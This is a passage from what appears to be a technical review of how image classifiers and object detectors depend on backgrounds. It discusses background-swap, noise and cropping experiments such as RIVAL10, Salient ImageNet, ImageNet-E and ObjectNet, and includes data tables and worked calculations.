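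On the photographs used for the search, accuracy in the second group fell from 49.8% on random pairings to 42.4% on the hardest one. But the hardest of 40,320 candidates will look harder than it is, because some of its difficulty is due to chance. After Li allowed for this, the lower bound on the drop was 1.3 points, short of the 3-point standard set in advance.

The better evidence comes from 1,600 new photographs, on which average accuracy fell from 50.3% to 43.7%, a drop of 6.6 points with a lower bound of 4.2. The average covers the 14 classifiers in the second group whose accuracy hardly changed when Li pasted objects back into their original photographs. On a further 1,600 photographs, accuracy fell by 7.1 points for the whole group.

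So hard backgrounds carry over from the first group to the second, though finding them may not require an exhaustive search. Li also took the hardest of 200 random pairings for the first group, and it lowered the second group's accuracy almost as much. The 1.2-point difference could be chance. The hardest pairing did not reliably reverse the order of any two classifiers, so it is mainly useful for showing how much accuracy each one loses.

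The drop varied widely across objects. The table shows how the first group's accuracy changed when a background replaced plain grey, which pairing was hardest, and how much the second group's accuracy dropped on new photographs compared with random pairings.

| Object | Least harmful background | Most harmful background | Background in the hardest pairing | Drop on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
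| Airplane | Clouds, −4.2 | Building, −51.3 | Building | 22.9 |
| Cat | Concrete wall, −2.0 | Grass, −23.9 | Grass | 6.4 |
| Truck | Sky, −0.5 | Sea, −21.4 | Sea | 13.9 |
| Car | Sea, −9.4 | Concrete wall, −21.0 | Clouds | −1.8 |
| Bus | Tree, −3.7 | Concrete wall, −16.0 | Concrete wall | 6.9 |
| Horse | Tree, −0.8 | Concrete wall, −14.5 | Snow | 2.6 |
| Train | Building, +1.3 | Sea, −3.8 | Tree | 0.2 |
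| Dog | Snow or sea, +0.4 | Building, −2.1 | Sky | 1.3 |

Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea account for about 70% of the overall drop on the new photographs. When Li removed those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6. That is too little to meet the standard, so the finding that hard pairings carry over depends heavily on those two pairings.

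Changing the background had almost no effect on the results for dogs. One reason may be the scoring, which adds up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes that belong to an object type. A classifier that spreads its probability across a hundred dog breeds still gets a high total for "dog". Airplanes would benefit less because ImageNet has very few airplane classes.

How odd an object looks to a person against a background is a poor predictor of how hard it is to classify there. Cars did best on the sea. Airplanes did worst on buildings, even though 37% of COCO's airplane photographs contain a building. Sky and clouds, which have little texture, caused some of the smaller drops for most objects.

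### Textured backgrounds

Results from 2023 also suggest that strongly textured backgrounds lower accuracy especially sharply. *ImageNet-E* describes tests on 4,352 photographs of animals from 373 classes. A ResNet-50 classified 92.7% of the originals correctly, and the table shows its accuracy when other images or patterns replaced the background. The "eight diagrams" are a traditional Chinese arrangement of broken and unbroken lines.

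| Background | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet background | 79.4% | 13.3 |
| Checks | 65.1% | 27.6 |
| Eight diagrams | 64.3% | 28.4 |
| Stripes | 62.9% | 29.8 |
| Leopard pattern | 57.2% | 35.5 |

All four patterns reduced this network's accuracy at least twice as much as random photographs did. The leopard pattern matches an ImageNet class, but this can explain only part of its effect, because checks and stripes were nearly as harmful. The experiment did not include a plain background, so it cannot show how much accuracy the network would have lost without any texture.

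In a related test, an image generator redrew each animal's surroundings, guided towards either simpler or more complex scenery. The same ResNet-50 lost 7.3 points with the simpler backgrounds and 13.4 with the more complex ones. It lost 2.0 points when the generator ran without this guidance, so the redrawing itself had little effect.

Training affected the size of these drops. A ResNet-50 with a newer training recipe lost 10.4 points on random backgrounds and 21.6 on the leopard pattern. Another version was trained on pictures with altered textures, a method meant to make networks rely more on shape. It lost less than the standard network on the leopard pattern (28.8 points) but more on the eight diagrams (42.8 points).

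### Small objects and objects in corners

The size of the object can matter more than the choice of background. Fatima and colleagues made the 2025 dataset Hard-Spurious-ImageNet by pasting resized object boxes onto scenes with their original objects removed. The boxes are 56, 84 or 112 pixels on each side and cover 6%, 14% or 25% of the image. The table shows how accuracy changed when a centred object was moved from its own scene to a random one.

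| Network | 56-pixel box | 84-pixel box | 112-pixel box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 59.6% → 20.2% | 74.4% → 50.8% | 79.8% → 67.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 45.8% → 11.8% | 62.2% → 23.4% | 72.4% → 55.9% |
| CoAtNet | 40.8% → 5.3% | 66.6% → 25.9% | 72.7% → 45.5% |
| Hiera | 49.5% → 4.6% | 67.6% → 21.8% | 74.1% → 47.3% |
| MViTv2 | 41.4% → 5.4% | 67.4% → 29.5% | 70.5% → 48.0% |

The networks lost 12 to 27 points with the largest box and 34 to 45 with the smallest. Four of the five lost slightly more points at 84 pixels than at 56, but only because they recognised so few of the smallest objects to begin with. As a share of the correct answers on the object's own scene, the loss grew steadily as the box shrank, from 16–37% to 32–68% to 66–91%.

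Simple arithmetic shows why small boxes should suffer more. A ResNet-50 divides its final features into a grid of cells and averages them before scoring the classes, so each class's score is the average of its scores across the grid. Let b be the share of the grid that the box covers. Suppose each cell inside the box favours the object's class over the background's class by g, and each cell outside favours the background's class by h. The object's class wins only if

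b · g > (1 − b) · h, or g / h > (1 − b) / b.

For the 112-pixel box, b is 1/4, so the object's evidence per cell must be more than 3 times as strong as the background's. The threshold is about 6 times for the 84-pixel box, 15 times for the 56-pixel box, and only 1.7 times for the box in the earlier worked example, which covers 37% of the input. In a real network each cell also responds to its neighbours, so the boundary between object and background evidence is less sharp.

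Shrinking an object also removes detail, which explains why accuracy fell even on the object's own scene. Fatima and colleagues further trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on images with equal numbers of every combination of size, position and background type. Its accuracy on 56-pixel objects on random scenes rose from 11.8% to 54.6%, close to the 62.3% it then scored on their own scenes. The smallest boxes therefore still held enough detail for much better results, and much of the original failure came from the features the network had learned to use.

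Position had a smaller effect than size. ConvNeXt-Base lost 6.5 points when the largest box moved from the centre to the top right corner of a random scene, and 47.3 when the box stayed in the centre but shrank to 56 pixels. ResNet-50 lost almost nothing when the largest box moved. *ImageNet-E* shows a similar pattern for cut-out animals that stayed on their own scenes. ResNet-50 lost 7.3 points when the animal filled 10% of the image and 21.3 when it filled 5%. Moving the smaller animal to a random position increased the loss to 26.5.

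Fatima and colleagues also combined small objects with backgrounds that strongly suggest another class. The objects were nine dog breeds and the box turtle, classes that ConvNeXt-Base seldom identified from the scene alone. The backgrounds came from classes it often identified with the object removed, such as volleyball, canoe and snorkel. Even with the largest box in the centre, its accuracy fell from 83.2% on the object's own scene to 45.4%, three times the drop with random backgrounds.

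Most of these objects were dogs, for which accuracy had hardly dropped in Li's test. The results probably differ because Li accepted any breed of dog as correct, while Fatima and colleagues required the exact breed. Some of the emptied scenes may also have still contained people or equipment associated with the wrong class. With 56-pixel boxes in the corner, ConvNeXt-Base recognised 1% of the objects and the other four networks recognised none.

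## What do Gaussian-noise backgrounds show?

A Gaussian-noise background shows no scene, so a drop in accuracy can't come from a misleading one, such as a beach or volleyball court in a donor photograph. Losing the original background may not explain the whole drop, though, because noise can disturb a classifier in other ways.

### Replacing the background and adding noise to it

With clipping to the range from 0 to 1 included, the formula for noise replacement is

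x′ = clip(m · x + (1 − m) · n), with n drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation σ.

For additive noise, it is

x′ = clip(x + (1 − m) · ε), with ε drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

As before, m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.

Replacing the background with Gaussian noise tests whether a classifier can recognize the object without the scene, and the noise's standard deviation σ affects only how the noise looks. If the noise is added to the background instead, σ controls how degraded the scene is, and the test measures how well the classifier handles that degradation.

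A background can remain recognisable under a lot of added noise, because random values partly cancel out when a network combines neighbouring pixels. Suppose a bright sky has a value of 0.8, the grass below it has a value of 0.4, and the noise has a σ of 0.25. A single sky pixel may now be darker than a grass pixel, but the noise typically shifts the average of a 16 by 16 pixel block by only 0.25/16, or about 0.016, so the sky and grass remain easy to tell apart. If adding noise hardly lowers accuracy, the classifier may have ignored the background, or it may still have recognised the scene.

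### Noise level and clipping

The noise level σ is measured on the same scale as the pixels, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In noise replacement with a σ of 0.25, clipping changes about 4.6% of the values, because 0 and 1 are each two standard deviations from the mean of 0.5.

With additive noise, the share also depends on the pixel's original brightness, so the table gives it for a mid-grey pixel and a bright one.

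| σ | Values clipped, pixel at 0.5 | Values clipped, pixel at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Almost none | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4.6% | 34% |
| 0.47 | 29% | 44% |
| 0.82 | 54% | 59% |

Clipping pixel values to the range 0 to 1 weakens the noise on very bright and very dark backgrounds, so the same σ does less damage to snow or a night sky than to a mid-grey wall. A pure white pixel can only get darker, so half of the noise values have no effect on it. At a σ of 0.25, white snow becomes a speckled light grey with an average pixel value of 0.90.

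Clipping also reduces the contrast of the scene beneath the noise. At a σ of 0.82, the difference between the sky and grass averages in the example shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.18. That is still much larger than the random variation between blocks of 256 pixels, so even very strong additive noise doesn't remove the broad layout of the scene.

### Why independent pixel noise is unlike a photograph

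Photographs have large areas of light and dark, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar values because they show the same surface. In ordinary Gaussian noise, each pixel's value is independent of its neighbours, so the noise looks very rough up close. From a distance it looks almost uniform because the averages of large blocks are nearly equal.

Some studies therefore use 1/f noise, in which the strength of each light-dark pattern is inversely proportional to its spatial frequency (f), the number of cycles across the image. A pattern with two cycles is ten times as strong as one with twenty. The result looks like blurred clouds, with a coarse structure similar to that of natural images but no recognisable objects.

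Another approach is to match the noise to the individual photograph. In *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, the replacement is

n = mean(x) + SD(x) · g,

where g is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and mean(x) and SD(x) come from the image's own pixels. The researchers chose this because blanking out a region would make the image very different from the training images. But it matches only average brightness and contrast, so neighbouring pixels remain unrelated.

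Matched noise can also preserve a faint clue to the original background. A photograph of a polar bear on snow produces pale noise, and a classifier may have learned to associate pale surroundings with polar bears. Noise with a fixed mean of 0.5 avoids this problem.

### The RIVAL10 experiment

The most detailed study of noise on objects and backgrounds is by Moayeri and colleagues (2022), who introduced the RIVAL10 dataset. It contains 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes: truck, car, plane, ship, cat, dog, equine, deer, frog and bird. Each class combines two ImageNet classes, such as ocean liners and container ships for ship, or goldfinches and house finches for bird.

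Paid workers marked and outlined 18 kinds of attribute, such as wings, wheels and floppy ears. Every photograph also has a mask of the whole object. In quality checks, the workers' outlines overlapped with reference outlines by 74.5% on average. Parts such as ears and tails are harder to trace than whole objects, so this figure may understate the quality of the object masks. Where a mask is wrong, some of the noise meant for the background falls on the object, or some meant for the object falls on the background.

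For their main comparison, Moayeri and colleagues took 17 networks, kept each one's learned features fixed, and trained only a new final layer to choose among the ten classes. Accuracy on unaltered test photographs ranged from 91.8% to 99.7%, so all the networks did the task well without added noise.

For each test photograph, the program made one set of images with noise on the object and another with noise on the background:

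x_fg = clip(x + m · ε) and x_bg = clip(x + (1 − m) · ε).

The seven noise levels ran in equal steps from 30/255 to 210/255, or about 0.12 to 0.82. The program drew new noise ten times at each level. Because the noise was added to the original background, a drop in accuracy shows sensitivity to a degraded background, not the effect of removing it completely.

### Relative foreground sensitivity

Networks differ in how well they tolerate noise anywhere in an image. To compare them, Moayeri and colleagues defined relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and a the mean of the two. Then

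RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a)).

The numerator is the gap between the two accuracies. The denominator is the largest gap possible between two accuracies with the same mean, given that each must be between 0% and 100%. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if noise on the object does more harm, zero if both do equal harm, and negative if noise on the background does more harm.

Suppose a network scores 85% with noise on the background and 65% with noise on the object. The mean is 75%, and the largest possible gap with that mean is 50 points, between 100% and 50%. The actual gap is 20 points, so the RFS is 20/50, or 0.40. If another network scores 55% and 35%, the gap is the same, but the mean is 45% and the largest possible gap is 90 points, so the RFS is 20/90, or 0.22.

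| Noise on background | Noise on object | Mean | Gap | Largest possible gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 65% | 75% | 20 | 50 | 0.40 |
| 55% | 35% | 45% | 20 | 90 | 0.22 |
| 99% | 97% | 98% | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |

The last two rows show why RFS alone does not measure background reliance. Both networks score 0.50, but if each gets 99.5% on unaltered photographs, noise on the background lowers one network's accuracy by half a point and the other's by almost 40 points. A network with a high score is more sensitive to the object than to the background, but it may still be very sensitive to the background.

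The score is also unstable when a network gets almost everything right. With accuracies of 99% and 97%, a change of one percentage point in either changes the RFS a lot. Even a network that guesses among ten classes gets about 10% right, so a gap that requires 0% accuracy is unrealistic. With a mean of 45%, the largest realistic gap is 70 points rather than 90, and the RFS in the second example would be 0.29 instead of 0.22.

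### Differences between networks

On average, the networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. Vision transformers tolerated noise better overall than ResNets, and larger networks tolerated it better than smaller ones, especially among the transformers.

At low noise levels, the transformers' RFS was sometimes below that of the ResNets, but it rose with stronger noise while the ResNets' RFS stayed about the same. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers adapt by attending less to the noisy region. Their RFS could also rise without any such adaptation. If a network's accuracy stays high with noisy backgrounds at every level but keeps falling with noisy objects, the gap between the two widens even though the network treats the background no differently.

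Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, which surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked background reliance to being easier to fool. Tripling the size of the adversarial changes used in training made little difference.

The size of the noise may help explain why adversarial training gave no protection. These ResNets had learned to withstand attacks (deliberately chosen pixel changes) with a total size of at most 3, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Even the weakest noise in RIVAL10, applied to half of a 224-by-224-pixel image, has a total size of about 32. Random noise does less harm than an attack of the same size, but this noise is much larger than the attacks covered in training.

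SimCLR had the next lowest score. It learns from unlabelled photographs by matching altered copies of the same picture. CLIP also scored lower than ordinary supervised training, for both ResNets and transformers.

DeiT networks had much lower scores than ViT networks, although both are vision transformers. DeiT was trained only on ImageNet, with many random alterations to the images, while ViT was also trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. Moayeri and colleagues suspect that the alterations made DeiT more sensitive to backgrounds. The difference in training data could matter just as much, and the experiment did not separate the two. Among the ViT networks, those that divided images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels scored lower than those with patches of 16 by 16.

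These patterns also appeared when the researchers compared only networks with about 23 million parameters, so network size does not explain them. That comparison left out the CLIP transformers, which had no version of that size.

Equal noise per pixel puts more noise in total on a large background than on a small object. To check for this bias, Moayeri and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same total noise on the object and the background, at eight levels from 25 to 200. The differences between networks stayed almost the same, although the differences between classes became slightly smaller.

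The researchers also replaced the background with plain grey, which removes the scene completely. Adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR, which had the lowest RFS, also lost the most accuracy in this test. Transformers did well, and when the researchers trained new final layers on the grey-background images, only the transformers reached high accuracy. This suggests that their features held more usable information about the object.

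### Ships and birds

The object's class had a large effect on RFS. To study single photographs, Moayeri and colleagues replaced accuracy in the RFS formula with the probability the network gave to the correct class. For example, a probability of 80% with noise on the object and 30% with noise on the background gives a score of −0.5/0.9, or −0.56. Many photographs of ships and birds had negative scores in several networks. (The researchers name cats instead of birds in one passage.) Classes differed less in DeiT and ViT, and ViT was more sensitive to the object in every class.

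Ships are large and have simple outlines, so they may remain recognisable under heavy noise. That would lower the RFS even if background noise did little harm, so a low score for ships does not by itself mean that the networks relied on water.

Heatmaps provide some further evidence. The researchers used Grad-CAM, which marks the regions that most influence a network's output, and looked at photographs where the marks fell mostly outside the object. The marked regions were water and coasts for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds. But networks with very different RFS had heatmaps that overlapped with the objects to similar degrees, so a heatmap is a poor substitute for changing the image and measuring the result.

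### Noise on particular features

RIVAL10 treats the whole background as one region. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) applied noise to particular features instead. They call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object, and "spurious" if it often appears with the object but is not part of it.

They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the features such networks learn often correspond to things people can name. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they took the five features that contributed most to the class's score. Five workers then looked at the photographs that activated each feature most strongly, along with heatmaps, and decided whether the feature belonged to the main object, another object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, and 93 of the classes had at least one spurious feature.

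For each feature, Singla and Feizi selected the 65 training photographs of the class in which it was strongest. The feature's activation map served as a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1. They added noise with the formula

x′ = x + σ · m · z,

where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Here m marks the region to damage, not the region to keep. With a σ of 0.25, the noise has its full strength where m is 1 and half of it where m is 0.5.

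They preferred additive noise to blacking out the region because the networks had not been trained on images with black patches. Noise also leaves the content visible, so an inaccurate mask does less harm.

The clearest result was for "drake", the male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Adding noise with a σ of 0.25 to any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points. With 65 photographs per feature, these drops amount to 27 and 3 photographs.

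This is strong evidence that the network used the water in those photographs, because noise at this level leaves the picture easy to recognise. It is weaker evidence about drakes in general, because the 65 photographs are about 5% of the class's training images, and Singla and Feizi chose them because the feature was especially strong. The network had probably also seen them in training.

In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature. A class can meet this condition fairly easily, because it needs only one important spurious feature and one unimportant core feature. Its other core features may matter much more.

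Singla and Feizi also combined the masks in each photograph and averaged over classes. In four networks (ResNet-50, Wide-ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7), noise on spurious regions and noise on core regions caused similar drops at every level. They conclude that the networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region.

RIVAL10's average result differs from Singla and Feizi's, with noise on the object lowering accuracy more than noise on the background. The choice of photographs probably explains part of the difference, since Singla and Feizi tested spurious features only in images where those features were strong. Their soft masks may also cover part of the object. Some spurious features are also things other than scenery, such as the fingers wearing the plaster for the class "band aid".

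Classes with the same accuracy on unaltered photographs could respond very differently to noise. The network classified every unaltered photograph of triumphal arches and ostriches correctly. With noise at a σ of 2.0 on the spurious regions, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches. Noise this strong hides nearly everything beneath it, and because a network's features combine neighbouring regions, the noise may also have disturbed the features of the ostrich itself.

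### Objects on Perlin noise

Perlin noise is a smooth random pattern that computer graphics programs use to imitate clouds and terrain. Like 1/f noise, it has coarse structure but shows no real scene. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used it as a background for objects from ImageNet.

A detector cut out the objects, and the researchers checked the results by hand for 120 classes. They removed cut-outs that covered less than 1% or more than 60% of the image, which left 2,055. They then placed each object, at its original size and position, on three backgrounds: plain black, continuous Perlin noise, and Perlin noise thresholded into hard-edged patches. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, for four CLIP networks of the same design and two versions of BEiTv2, another vision transformer.

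| Network | Black | Thresholded Perlin noise | Continuous Perlin noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, MetaCLIP 400M data | 20.5% | 22.0% | 27.5% |
| CLIP, full MetaCLIP data | 19.0% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| CLIP, DFN-2B data | 16.4% | 17.9% | 21.4% |
| CLIP, EVA02 | 13.6% | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| BEiTv2, ImageNet only | 9.8% | 15.1% | 61.1% |
| BEiTv2, also ImageNet-21k | 10.8% | 11.8% | 23.9% |

All three backgrounds remove the original scene, and the objects are identical, so differences between the columns must come from the new background. For the CLIP networks, continuous Perlin noise raised the loss by 4 to 7 points compared with a black background.

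Perlin noise raised the loss of the BEiTv2 trained only on ImageNet by 51 points, to 61.1%. This doesn't show that the network relied on the original background, because it had the smallest loss of all six networks on black and so could recognise most of the objects without their scenes. Extra training on the larger ImageNet-21k collection reduced the loss on Perlin noise to 23.9% but made almost no difference on black, so the extra data seems to have helped the network handle the noise pattern rather than the missing scene.

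Coarse noise sometimes does no more harm than a plain background. Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 points on black, white and 1/f backgrounds, with little difference between the three. The effect of noise appears to depend on the details of the pattern and on the network, so a result for one pattern may not apply to another.

### Object detectors on colours, gradients and noise

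An object detector draws boxes around objects as well as naming them. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested five detectors on 4,952 photographs from COCO. They kept all the annotated objects and replaced the rest of each image with a solid colour, a smooth gradient or low-frequency noise, which varies gradually across the image.

The table shows averages for the five detectors. Average precision is a standard score that reflects both missed objects and false detections. A value of 1 means the score is the same as on the original photographs.

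| Background | Relative average precision | Missed objects | False detections | All detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid colour | 0.95 | +13.3% | −41.4% | −15.8% |
| Smooth gradient | 0.91 | +19.6% | −36.8% | −17.2% |
| Low-frequency noise | 0.82 | +32.4% | −52.2% | −27.6% |

Low-frequency noise harmed detection the most, although none of the three backgrounds contained a scene. Missed objects increased by 10.8% to 67.1% on the noise, depending on the detector. One detector, YOLO26M, had higher average precision on solid colours. False detections decreased on all three backgrounds, probably because artificial backgrounds contain no unmarked objects.

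The detectors mainly failed by overlooking objects rather than misnaming them. On gradient and noise backgrounds, they more often failed to propose any well-placed box for an object. When they did propose one, their confidence fell less. Lowering the confidence threshold for reporting an object would therefore recover only some of the missed objects.

The researchers also placed objects on photographs of real scenes, after removing scenes that contained detectable objects. Missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, far more than on the artificial backgrounds. But this test used 1,079 photographs, each with a single annotated object from one of 30 chosen classes, while the tests on artificial backgrounds used nearly all the photographs.

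The percentage increases in misses also depend on how many objects a detector already missed. Sixteen further misses are an increase of 160% if it already misses 10 of 100 lone objects, but only 40% if it already misses 40 of 100 objects in crowded photographs. The difference between real and artificial backgrounds is much smaller when measured by average precision. The five detectors kept 78% to 93% of their original average precision on real scenes, about the same as on gradients and noise.

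Zlotnikov and colleagues also scored how often each type of object appears in each type of scene. Detectors did best on pairings with middling scores. Compared with the original photographs, the share of objects that received a well-placed box fell by 22.5% in the least associated fifth of pairings, 3.6% in the middle fifth and 9.9% in the most associated fifth. The researchers suggest that detectors learn detailed patterns of lighting and size in familiar scenes, which pasted objects can violate. That can't fully explain the result, because unaltered photographs showed a similar, weaker pattern.

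The curve differs from the steady decline that Bersch and colleagues found in classifiers, but the tasks and the measures of distance differ too.

### Noise compared with photographs

A study can compare noise with image replacement directly only if it uses the same photographs, boxes and networks for both. Among box-based tests on ImageNet, the one by Sehwag and colleagues comes closest to this. Besides their main tests on white and textured backgrounds, they tested ResNet-18 on Gaussian noise, uniform noise (in which every value is equally likely), and plain green, yellow and grey backgrounds. They report "a similar drop" for all of these but give no figures for the noise.

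That leaves a wide range of possible values, because white and textured backgrounds had very different effects on the two smaller collections with reported figures.

| Collection | Original | White background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 95% | 75% | 46% |
| Caltech101 | 94% | 85% | 74% |

Textured backgrounds lowered scores by more than twice as many points as plain white ones on both collections. Both backgrounds remove the original scene, so the additional loss must come from the texture. If Gaussian noise had the same effect as plain colours, it would be a mild test compared with textures, but the published results do not establish whether it does.

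The cut-outs in ImageNet-BG could provide a cleaner comparison, because that toolkit places the same objects on real scenes and on Gaussian noise. A box-based version would keep the original bounding boxes and test each photograph with noise, a donor background from the object's own class, and a donor background from a random class. Suppose a classifier scores 72% with noise, 74% with same-class donors and 64% with random donors. The 8-point gap between noise and random donors would suggest that random donors mislead the classifier as well as removing the original scene. If the score with noise were 55% instead, the noise itself would be the more likely problem, because a random background is no more reliably helpful than noise.

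## How well do classifiers do on the background alone and on the object alone?

A background-only test helps to explain why accuracy falls when the background is replaced. If a classifier can identify the missing object from the original background far more often than chance, losing that background could plausibly have caused errors. If it can't, this explanation is weaker but still possible, because the background may help only when the object is visible. For example, a classifier might be unable to guess what a black patch in a kitchen covers, but still use the kitchen to recognize a blurry white disc as a plate rather than a frisbee.

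### Training one network on objects and another on backgrounds

In *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, Zhu, Xie and Yuille used ImageNet's bounding boxes to make two versions of the dataset. For the background version, they painted every box black. For the object version, they cropped each photograph to the smallest rectangle that held all its boxes and painted any space between the boxes black.

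The object version had 544,539 training images. The background version had 289,031, because the researchers dropped images where the object's bounding box filled more than half of the image. They kept all 50,000 test images, so some of the test backgrounds were almost entirely black.

They trained a separate AlexNet on each version and another on the original photographs. They trained a fourth, the hybrid network, on crops of the photographs that had bounding boxes and on the whole photograph otherwise. The table shows each network's top-1 accuracy on all three kinds of test image.

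| Training images | Whole photographs | Objects only | Backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.2% | 50.7% | 3.8% |
| Objects | 33.4% | 60.8% | 1.4% |
| Backgrounds | 4.3% | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| Hybrid | 52.9% | 61.3% | 3.5% |

The network trained only on backgrounds reached 14.4% accuracy, a measure of how much information about the object's class the backgrounds hold. The ordinary network, trained on whole photographs, reached 3.8% on backgrounds alone, which is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing but only about a quarter of the background-trained network's accuracy. A study of background reliance should quote the 3.8%, because it reflects what a classifier picks up from backgrounds when objects are also there to learn from.

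Both numbers are approximate. A stronger network than AlexNet would probably extract more information from the backgrounds, and the nearly black test images also lowered the 14.4%. But the black rectangles show the object's size and proportions, which could have raised it, and Xiao and colleagues criticise them for introducing biases. The 3.8% may understate how well the ordinary network can use scenery, because it wasn't trained on images with large black rectangles.

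Unfamiliar images also complicate the object-only results. The ordinary network lost 7.5 points on the crops, perhaps because it had learned to use the scene, because it had rarely been trained on such tight crops, or both. The crops did hold enough information for good results. The object-trained network scored 60.8% on them, more than the ordinary network scored on whole photographs, despite training on fewer than half as many images.

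The background added little when the object was also available. Zhu and colleagues fed each object to the object-trained network and its background to the background-trained one, then took a weighted sum of their scores. Accuracy rose from 60.8% to 61.8%. If the background network were equally accurate whether or not the object network was right, it would be the only one to get about 5.6% of the test photographs right, and always choosing the correct network would have raised accuracy by about 5.6 points. The much smaller actual gain suggests that the two networks mostly succeeded on the same photographs, or that a weighted sum was a poor way to combine them.

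The networks also learned different features. Some of the object network's filters responded to dog faces and shop fronts, while one of the background network's filters responded to outdoor scenes shared by jetties, viaducts and space shuttles. The background network did better on photographs with small objects, which leave more of the scene visible.

### People and the network

Few people can remember 1,000 classes, so Zhu and colleagues merged them into 127 and asked volunteers who knew the merged classes to name the objects. Each volunteer could give five answers per image.

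| Test images | People, first answer | Network, first answer | People, any of five | Network, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds only | 18.4% | 41.7% | 39.8% | 73.8% |
| Objects only | 81.3% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 93.9% |

People did somewhat better on objects and much worse on backgrounds. The researchers conclude that networks put more emphasis on context than people do.

The network tested on backgrounds had trained on hundreds of thousands of images with black rectangles, while the volunteers apparently had no such practice. The result therefore shows that a specially trained network can extract more from these backgrounds than people can. The study doesn't establish whether an ordinary classifier uses context more than people do, because it gives no 127-class score for the ordinary network on backgrounds.

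The human test also used only 256 images, so the volunteers' 18.4% has a sampling error of about ±5 points. That is small compared with the 23-point gap, but nearly as large as the 6-point gap on objects. The paper does not give the number of volunteers. Each image took about two minutes, so all 256 would take one person more than eight hours, and the group was probably small.

The choice of images may also have favoured the network. The 256 images covered all 127 classes, which a random sample of that size would almost certainly fail to do, so rare classes must have been over-represented. The network was scored on all 50,000 test images, in which some merged classes are much more common than others. A network can gain from guessing a common class when the background is uninformative, and this strategy would have helped the volunteers less.

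Later experiments on people address some of these problems. *Lift-the-flap* (2019) hid an object behind a black box and let participants name it with any single word, so nobody had to remember a list of classes. An answer counted as correct if it matched a word given by any of ten other people who had seen the object. *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* (2022) trained participants before asking them to identify hidden objects in videos. It varied how much of the surroundings was visible and how blurred they were, which can show what kind of context people need.

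### When removing the background helps

In some photographs, the background mainly makes the object harder to classify. ObjectNet is a test set of household objects that paid workers photographed in varied rooms and from varied angles. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and in the ObjectNet paper, classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that ObjectNet's photographs are more cluttered than ImageNet's, so a classifier may fail because it has to guess which object the label refers to. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 photographs from the classes the two datasets share, then tested six ImageNet-trained networks on the crops. The networks were 20 to 30 percentage points more accurate on the crops than on the whole photographs. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

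*Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) found a gain of only 10 to 15 points when comparing the crops with the accuracies ObjectNet's creators published for whole photographs. Borji's own accuracies on whole photographs were lower, perhaps because the creators combined predictions from several altered copies of each image. The larger gain, measured against Borji's own accuracies, is the fairer estimate of the effect of cropping because it uses the same code for both conditions. Borji estimates that a gap of at least 15 points between ObjectNet and ImageNet remains after cropping, so the unusual angles and objects matter too.

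Some of the gain may have come from enlarging the objects rather than from removing clutter. *Automating Visual Recognition of Leprosy in Wild Chimpanzees* (2026) reports a partial check, in which three networks classified whole frames at 224 by 224 pixels and again at 896 by 896. Giving each animal 16 times as many pixels brought only modest gains for two of the networks, and all three did better on crops than on frames of either size. The researchers conclude that removing irrelevant scenery and other animals helped in its own right. Cropping also gives the classifier the animal's location, which enlarging the frame does not.

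Another possible explanation is that the networks had learned from images more like the crops. To test this, Borji took 1,000 COCO photographs from ten classes and further trained a separate ResNet-18 on each of three versions: whole photographs, boxes, and objects cut out along their outlines on a dark background. Each network was then tested on the same kind of image it had been further trained on. Accuracy was 66.9% on whole photographs, 78.0% on boxes and 80.3% on cut-outs. The 2.3-point advantage of cut-outs over boxes is only seven of the 300 test photographs and could be chance. The 11-point advantage of boxes over whole photographs is more convincing, but each class had only 70 training photographs, probably too few for a network to learn which parts of a scene to ignore.

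### When it hurts

ImageNet's objects are usually large and central, so there is less clutter to remove. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) repeated the tests with and without objects on six pretrained networks, blacking out either the bounding boxes or everything outside them.

| Network | Whole photograph | Objects only | Backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 42.4% | 3.7% |
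| ResNet-18 | 69.5% | 59.8% | 4.9% |
| VGG-16 | 71.4% | 63.8% | 5.4% |
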